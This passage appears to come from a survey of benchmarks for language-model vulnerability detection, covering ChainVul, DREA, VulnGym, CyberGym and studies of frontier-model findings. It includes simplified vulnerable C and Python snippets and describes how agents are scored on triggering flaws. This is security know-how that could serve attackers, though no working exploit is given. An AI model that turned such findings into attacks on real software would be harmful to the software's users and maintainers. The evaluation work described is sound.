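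Filtering removes the samples that the teachers cannot solve, so the student trains on flaws that larger models already find. The written rules in VulnLLM-R and the reinforcement learning in *VULPO* are both attempts to overcome this limitation.

The test sets also differ. VulnLLM-R's test includes textbook flaws from Juliet, and it includes real functions only if they contain enough context to decide whether they are vulnerable. On *VULPO*'s pairs, which use real code and require the answer to identify the flaw that the developer fixed, VulnLLM-R found only 7% of the flaws. The prompts in that test may not have suited it, but a model that had learned to analyse C code should have done better.

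Huang and colleagues count any alarm on fixed code as an error, while *VULPO* counts it only if the model claims that the original flaw is still there. The 4-billion-parameter model made that claim for 12% of the fixed functions, but it may have flagged many others for unrelated reasons. The 12% therefore can't be compared with TrapEval's 47%, and it doesn't measure how many warnings a developer should expect.

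The two tests also give the models different amounts of code. TrapEval provides a single function, while *VULPO* adds type definitions, global variables and other functions up to two calls away. This added code can reveal a flaw like the one in CVE-2025-21982.

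## Detection across several files and whole repositories

Many flaws can be recognized only by reading code from several functions or files together. Models judge such flaws better when the prompt contains the extra code, and agents can often fetch it themselves. Searching a whole project is much harder. In one 2026 test, the best agent located 7 of 31 difficult flaws, even with a written description of each. That test included no models from the leading closed laboratories, whose models score above 80% on a benchmark that checks each answer by running it and have found many unknown flaws in real software.

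### A null pointer from another file

The section on scoring used a C mail program that crashes when its list of messages is empty. This version, still simplified, adds the helper function that causes the trouble:

```c
/* nntp.c */
info = ctx->data;
messages = new_array(length);
store(messages[i], info->group);

/* memory.c */
void *new_array(size_t n) {
    if (n == 0)
        return NULL;
    void *p = calloc(n, 1);
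    if (p == NULL)
        exit(1);
    return p;
}
```

The developer's fix adds a check on `messages` to `nntp.c` and leaves `memory.c` unchanged. A dataset built from the patch therefore contains only the code from `nntp.c`, which doesn't show whether `new_array` can return a null pointer. A model might guess that it can, because most allocation functions return null when memory runs out. That guess leads to the right verdict for the wrong reason, since `new_array` stops the program when memory runs out and returns null only when `length` is zero.

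A fixed rule for adding surrounding code can bring in mostly irrelevant code. The real function has 67 direct callers and callees, and only one of them matters for this flaw.

### ChainVul

Sun and colleagues built ChainVul to give models the code that explains each flaw and little else. They took CVEs from MegaVul, kept those with a GitHub repository under 200 MB and working reference links, and sampled 1,000 of the 2,129 that remained. For each one, they extracted a "root-cause chain", which consists of the relevant statements and the conditions that trigger the flaw. The mail program has three conditions:

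- the helper returns a null pointer (the source);
- the caller stores that pointer in `messages` (the propagation);
- the caller reads memory through `messages` (the sink).

A language model, GPT-5.3-Codex, does most of the extraction:

1. It condenses the web pages, issues and commits linked from the CVE record into a short description.
2. Starting from the patched lines, it writes queries for Joern, a static analysis tool, which returns related statements. It repeats this until it understands every function that matters, either from its name or from its code. The name `calloc` is clear enough, but the model has to read the code of `new_array`.
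3. It derives the conditions and drops any that hold on only one route to the crash.
4. A program collects the whole function, type definition or macro around each statement, then applies the fix to produce the safe version.

The search took 3.6 rounds on average. A program compares every extracted statement with the source and discards any that the model made up.

Three annotators checked 100 samples by hand. The chains contained 87.8% of the statements that the annotators considered essential, and the conditions were right in 98 of the samples. Because step 4 includes whole functions, the code in the final prompts covers 97.4% of the essential statements, with a median length of 2,200 tokens. Prompts that instead included whole patched files, or the callers and callees of the patched functions, were 3 to 100 times as long and covered fewer of the essential statements.

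The patches touched several functions in 40.8% of the samples, while the code that explains the flaw spanned several functions in 70.3%. In 59.7% of the samples, explaining the flaw required code that the patch didn't touch, though that count includes samples where the only addition was a type definition or other minor code. The share depends on how much proof a reader demands. Risse and colleagues' reviewers needed outside code for every flaw they confirmed, because they also wanted to know whether a caller could pass in the dangerous value.

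#### What the extra code adds

Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash (with and without reasoning) on 300 samples, once with the patched code alone and once with the fuller context. Where these two inputs differed, the fuller context raised F1 by 7.5 to 13 points and paired accuracy by 6 to 16 points. Those samples remained harder than the others for every model except GPT-5.5, which did about equally well on both groups.

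A developer would probably see a smaller gain. Sun and colleagues chose the extra code by working backwards from a known flaw, so the prompt also reveals which few functions matter, which someone auditing new code would not know.

GPT-5.5 gained more from the fuller context when detecting use-after-free flaws and infinite loops than when detecting wrong calculations (CWE-682) and injection flaws. The first two depend on a sequence of operations that may be far apart. A wrong calculation is usually visible in one place, and so is an injection flaw, where a single statement runs untrusted input.

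#### What stricter matching changes

ChainVul's judge model, GPT-5.5, counts a report as correct only if it cites the chain's key statements and agrees with the chain's conditions. To test this rule, Sun and colleagues had people read 400 reports from the four models and decide whether each described the real flaw. They compared those decisions with the judge's and with a lenient rule that accepts any report.

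| Model that wrote the reports | Lenient rule agrees with people | Root-cause rule agrees with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no reasoning | 56% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning | 40% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 35% | 73% |

These figures measure the scoring rule, not the models' detection ability, but they also show how much a lenient benchmark overrates each model. The lenient rule can err only by accepting a report about something else, which it did for 42% of GPT-5.5's reports and 65% of Qwen's. A benchmark that only checks for the word "vulnerable" would therefore overrate Qwen the most.

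The stricter rule is still wrong about a quarter of the time, which is a lot for a benchmark whose main advantage is supposed to be precise scoring. This may be partly because a report must cite every key statement. The real mail function uses the null pointer in two places, and both count as key, so a correct report that traces the crash to only one of them would fail. When Sun and colleagues replaced the judge's decisions with human ones, the four models kept the same ranking, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores.

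#### Agents on ChainVul

An agent can open files itself, so it may not need anyone to collect the relevant code. Sun and colleagues ran two agent programs, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, with GPT-5.5 and with DeepSeek-V4-Flash without reasoning. They compared agents that could read the whole repository with agents given a copy in which every irrelevant line was blanked out. The agents with the blanked-out copy did only slightly better, so the ordinary agents were already finding most of what they needed.

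The agents' logs support this. The ordinary agents had opened 95.6% of the key statements for the flaws they detected and 87.2% for the flaws they missed. In most failures, then, the agent had opened the relevant code but didn't recognise the flaw. The experiment appears to have started each agent from the patched code, which makes the search much easier than in a project where nobody has pointed to a suspicious function.

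Sun and colleagues also gave the same code to a plain model and to an agent built on that model. DeepSeek's paired accuracy was 15 points higher as an agent, and its F1 was nearly 12 points higher. GPT-5.5 scored about one point lower as an agent. Working in steps may have made up for DeepSeek's reasoning being switched off, while GPT-5.5 could already use the code in one pass.

### Starting from one suspicious function

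JitVul, the 2025 benchmark that supplied the mail-program example, gives the agent a chosen function and lets it look up other code. It pairs the commit that introduced a flaw with the commit that fixed it and measures paired accuracy. *VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) credits JitVul as the first benchmark to test tool-using agents on finding vulnerabilities in repositories.

RepoPairBench has the same starting point. Sun and Meng (2026), in *DREA*, collected 100 pairs of vulnerable and fixed Python functions from CVEs of 2021 to 2025, each with the full project as it stood before and after the fix. One pair, CVE-2021-43781, comes from a library that manages draft documents. Simplified, the vulnerable function is:

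```python
def publish(self, draft_id, user):
    self.require_permission(user, "publish")
    draft = self.load(draft_id)
    return self.make_public(draft)
```

The function is unsafe even though it checks a permission before doing anything else. It checks whether the user may publish in general, not whether they may publish this draft, and the project's default rule allows everyone to publish. An attacker can therefore publish another person's draft by supplying its number. The evidence is in other files, where the default rule is defined and where the neighbouring functions for reading, editing and deleting all pass the draft to the permission check. The fix makes `publish` pass the draft too.

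Sun and Meng compared four ways of giving a model the code. The first three were the function alone, the whole file, and the function plus tools for searching the repository. In the fourth, their own system DREA, the model directs a smaller model that searches the repository and returns short summaries. The gap in the table is again the share of flaws found minus the share of fixed code flagged.

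| Model | Setup | Flaws found | Fixed code flagged | Gap | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Function only | 39% | 32% | 7 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Whole file | 57% | 41% | 16 | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Model with tools | 73% | 64% | 9 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DREA | 80% | 45% | 35 | 42% |
| GLM-4.7 | Function only | 54% | 43% | 11 | 26% |
| GLM-4.7 | DREA | 59% | 38% | 21 | 34% |
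| GPT-5.2 | Function only | 42% | 25% | 17 | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | DREA | 53% | 28% | 25 | 30% |

With tools alone, DeepSeek found far more flaws, but its false alarms rose nearly as much, so its overall results barely improved. Pasting in the whole file worked better. Sun and Meng suspect that the model was overwhelmed by raw code, since it read about 442,000 tokens per function, against 88,000 for the directing model in DREA. They acknowledge that DREA's advantage may also come partly from having a second model. They tried the two intermediate setups only on DeepSeek, which gained the most from DREA. GLM-4.7's gain of 8 pairs in 100 could be due to chance.

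The gain is also smaller when a detection counts only if its explanation is correct. Sun and Meng had GPT-4.1 compare each correct "vulnerable" verdict with the CVE record and the fix, and it rejected the reasoning behind 55% of DeepSeek's detections under DREA. Out of 100 flaws, DeepSeek found and correctly explained 23 with the function alone and 36 with DREA. GPT-5.2 went from 31 to 36, and GLM-4.7 from 29 to 32.

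DeepSeek used 37% more tokens on the flaws it missed than on those it found, presumably because it kept searching when it found no clear evidence of a flaw. Missing access controls (CWE-284) were among the hardest flaws, and none of the three models got more than 20% of those pairs right. The models did much better on flaws in which untrusted input visibly flows into a dangerous operation.

### VulnGym

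VulnGym does not preselect the function to examine. Ji and colleagues began with 3,632 high-severity security advisories that GitHub had reviewed. They kept only advisories from November 2025 to April 2026, to avoid the models' training data, and only those for projects with more than 10,000 stars. This left 184 advisories in 23 projects.

For each advisory, they recorded every route by which an attacker can reach the flaw, 408 in all. A route has three parts, each tied to exact lines of code. The entry point is where outside input arrives, such as a web request handler. The critical operation is where the damage happens, or where a security check is missing. The trace lists the steps between them. In the chat interface Open WebUI, for instance, a user can save a prompt that contains hidden script, and the text passes through several components until one inserts it into a web page as live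 HTML. Two reviewers checked every route, and a third settled disagreements.

The benchmark has four tasks. The table gives the best result on the 31 hardest advisories, those whose traces have at least nine steps.

| Task | What the agent receives besides the repository | What it must find | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full detection | The advisory's title and description | Entry point, critical operation and trace | 7 of 31 advisories |
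| Entry points | The critical operation | Where an attacker can get in | 18.6% found |
| Critical operations | The entry point | Where the damage happens | 30.2% found |
| Trace | Both ends | The steps between them | 36.4% similarity |

A location counts as found if the agent names the right file and a line within five of the correct one. For full detection, both ends of one route must match. Trace similarity is

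similarity = 1 − D(P, G) / max(n, m)

where D is the number of steps that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the agent's trace P into the reference trace G, and n and m are the lengths of the two traces. If both have ten steps and six need replacing, the similarity is 40%.

Even the full task is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because the agent has read a description of what it is looking for. VulnGym also has no fixed versions of the code, so the full task can't show how often an agent would report a flaw that isn't there. The narrower tasks give some idea, since at most 11% of the locations an agent named were correct even when it was given one end of the route.

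Ji and colleagues ran three large open-weight models in three agent programs. The table shows how many of the 31 hard advisories each combination got right.

| Agent program | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.2 | MiniMax-M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| OpenHands | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| MiniSWE | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The paper calls these frontier models, but the test included none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program, ran other companies' models. The results are therefore weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026. The differences between cells are also too small to rank the models or the programs.

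Larger Qwen3.5 models did better, though not at every step up in size. When run in Claude Code, the versions with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters found none of the hard advisories. The 27-billion-parameter version found four, which was also the most that any of the three larger versions found in Claude Code.

In 27% of the 347 failed attempts, the agent found the right file for neither the entry point nor the critical operation. In another 30%, it reached a correct file but no correct line, though some of those answers may have been reasonable but outside the five-line limit. Agents found only the critical operation in 23% of the failures and only the entry point in 9%.

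Developers deciding which flaw to fix first need to know whether an attacker can reach it, so leaving the entry point out of a report matters in practice. But a benchmark that requires the entry point gives a score of zero to an agent that finds the bug but not the entry point.

### Benchmarks that run the exploit

To check a finding, *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) requires an input that makes the program crash, which is less crude than matching line numbers. The benchmark contains 1,507 memory flaws from 188 open-source projects, all found by Google's automated fuzzing service. The typical project has about 1,100 files and 387,000 lines of code. An agent receives the vulnerable code and a short description of the flaw, and can submit inputs and see the results. It succeeds if its input triggers a memory error in the vulnerable version but not in the fixed one.

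This check resembles a patched pair, but a model can't pass it by guessing, and it accepts any working route to the flaw. However, it covers only flaws that such tools can detect, mostly memory errors in C and C++, so it could not include CVE-2021-43781.

Scores have risen quickly. In 2025, the best result without extended reasoning was 17.9%, from Claude Sonnet 4, and GPT-5 with high reasoning effort reached 22.0% on a subset of 300 flaws. According to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, GPT-5.5 scores 81.8%, Claude Mythos 5 83.8%, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work, 85.6%. All the flaws became public in April 2025 or earlier, so the fixes may have been in the training data of some newer models. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between flaws from before and after the training cutoffs of four models,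 but those models were much weaker.

A high CyberGym score shows that a model can trigger a flaw once someone has described it. When Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 without the descriptions, its success rate fell from about 9% to 3.5%. This setting is closer to real detection, but it is harsh because an agent that triggers a different real flaw gets no credit.

While testing, Wang and colleagues happened to find inputs that crashed even the latest versions of some programs. They also ran a separate search of 431 projects, in which GPT-5 found 22 new flaws and GPT-4.1 found 7. Together, the tests and the search uncovered 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities.

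Newer benchmarks test more than detection. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tests discovery, proof and repair together on 920 flaws in 139 projects. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) scores agents on finding and patching bugs. Its top three on 5 November 2026 were a model called Wonder (80.4%), GPT-6 Sol (78.0%) and Gemini 4 Argon (77.9%).

### What frontier models find in real software

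In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and distinguishes finding flaws from exploiting them.

To measure how well models exploit flaws, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Models quickly approach the maximum score on these tests. In June, Epoch AI considered CyberGym essentially saturated and pointed to ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, as a newer test on which models could still improve. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* later reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench.

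The gain in finding flaws is less clear. As far as Epoch AI knew, the best models had already saturated every benchmark for it, so it counted published CVEs instead. The number of serious vulnerabilities from 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the programme, and much of the rise may have come from people searching more. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

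Results from the data-transfer library curl support that reading. Its developers had already used several AI scanners when Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl is also one of the most heavily audited programs, so there may have been little left for any tool to find.

*Needles and haystacks*, a small experiment by Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave five models a whole file from the OpenBSD operating system and asked them to find the vulnerability. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and each had eight tries. None gave a completely correct answer. Qwen 3.6-plus named the right function in all eight tries, but only once as its main finding. The prompt was deliberately plain and the models had no tools, so the experiment is a weak test of what they could do as agents.

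#### How many of the reports are right

Most of the published figures concern Mythos Preview. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, Anthropic ran it on 281 open-source projects and found 23,019 candidate flaws. Outside security firms reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, or 91%. By 22 May 2026, the other 21,119 had no outside review, and developers had fixed 97 flaws. If the reviewers received the most convincing candidates first, the share of real flaws among the rest would be lower.

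Commercial users had a less favourable experience. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of about 30% at the security company Palo Alto Networks, across its work with Mythos, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5-Cyber. This is probably the share of alarms that were wrong, not the share of safe code that was flagged. The rate fell as the company trained the model on the environment it was searching, although "trained" could mean fine-tuning the model or just giving it more information about the products.

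Both figures are far better than the precision of fine-tuned detectors on realistic mixes of code. For example, one in sixteen of CodeLlama's alarms was correct. The comparison is loose because frontier agents can test a suspicion before reporting it, and companies count any real flaw as a correct finding, not only the one listed in a dataset.

#### The Echo study

A November 2026 study suggests that a single model misses many vulnerabilities. Echo, a software supply chain company, ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.3 on three widely used open-source projects, with the same search procedure and checks. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that the models produced 446 findings, which Echo cut to 121 distinct issues by removing repeats, false alarms and findings in code that an attacker can't reach.

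| Found by | Issues |
|---|---|
| All three models | 1 |
| Two models | 20 |
| One model only | 100 |

If three capable models find sets of vulnerabilities that barely overlap, each has probably found only a small part of the total. But some of the variation may not come from the choice of model, since language models often give different answers when they repeat a task. Echo's figures don't include a comparison between two runs of the same model.

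Mythos had the most confirmed findings and cost about $303. GLM-5.3 cost $22 and found issues that Mythos missed, but it was the worst of the three models at judging what an attacker could exploit. The models rated 45% of the issues high or critical, and only 26% kept that rating after testing.

Echo has an interest in these results, since its co-founder used them to argue that companies need more help validating and fixing flaws. It hasn't named the three projects because it is still reporting the flaws to their developers, so outsiders can't yet check the count.

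### Fine-tuned models in the same kind of test

VulnLLM-R is the clearest case of a fine-tuned detector working on whole projects. In the same agent, it was cheaper and more selective than larger models not fine-tuned for detection, but it did not find more flaws.

Wang and colleagues tested three 32-billion-parameter models that other teams had fine-tuned for general software engineering, not for security. These models do well on fixing ordinary bugs, but none solved more than 2% of CyberGym, compared with 9% for GPT-4.1. Training on one kind of repository work evidently didn't carry over to another. The same models weren't tested before fine-tuning, so the experiment can't show whether fine-tuning lowered their scores.

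Small models without fine-tuning have since become useful on some of these tasks. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen models with 4 to 35 billion parameters, about the size of most fine-tuned detectors, three times on each of ten CyberGym flaws. The 4-billion-parameter model succeeded in 14 of its 30 runs, and the best models succeeded in 21. Two of the ten flaws are very easy to reproduce because almost any file triggers them, even an empty one.

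Almost every run examined named the right function and the right cause, though the description often gives both. The models failed at building an input that triggers the flaw. One flaw is in code that reads MNG image files, whose first byte must be 8A in hexadecimal. Many runs wrote 89, the first byte of the more common PNG format, so the program rejected the file before reaching the flaw. One run submitted 243 different files with that mistake. None of the 13 runs that never got the byte right succeeded, compared with 12 of the 16 that had it right from the start.

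Newer versions of the same model family did much better. On the four hardest flaws, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 succeeded in 1 of 12 runs, Qwen3.6 in 4, and Qwen3.8 in 8 when it used a faster, compressed format. The uncompressed Qwen3.8 succeeded in only 4, but the two-hour limit cut off 7 of its runs. The next release of a base model could therefore match or beat a detector fine-tuned from the current one.

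Among the largest models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber allow a more direct comparison, since OpenAI built the second from the first. The specialised version scored 4 points higher on CyberGym, where there was little room for improvement, and 7 points higher on SEC-bench Pro (70% against 63%). On ExploitGym, a harder test of turning known flaws into working attacks, it scored 40% against 26%. Some of that gain may come from extra training and some from a greater willingness to carry out requests that the general model refuses. All three benchmarks test how well a model demonstrates a flaw, so they can't show whether specialisation also helps it notice one.
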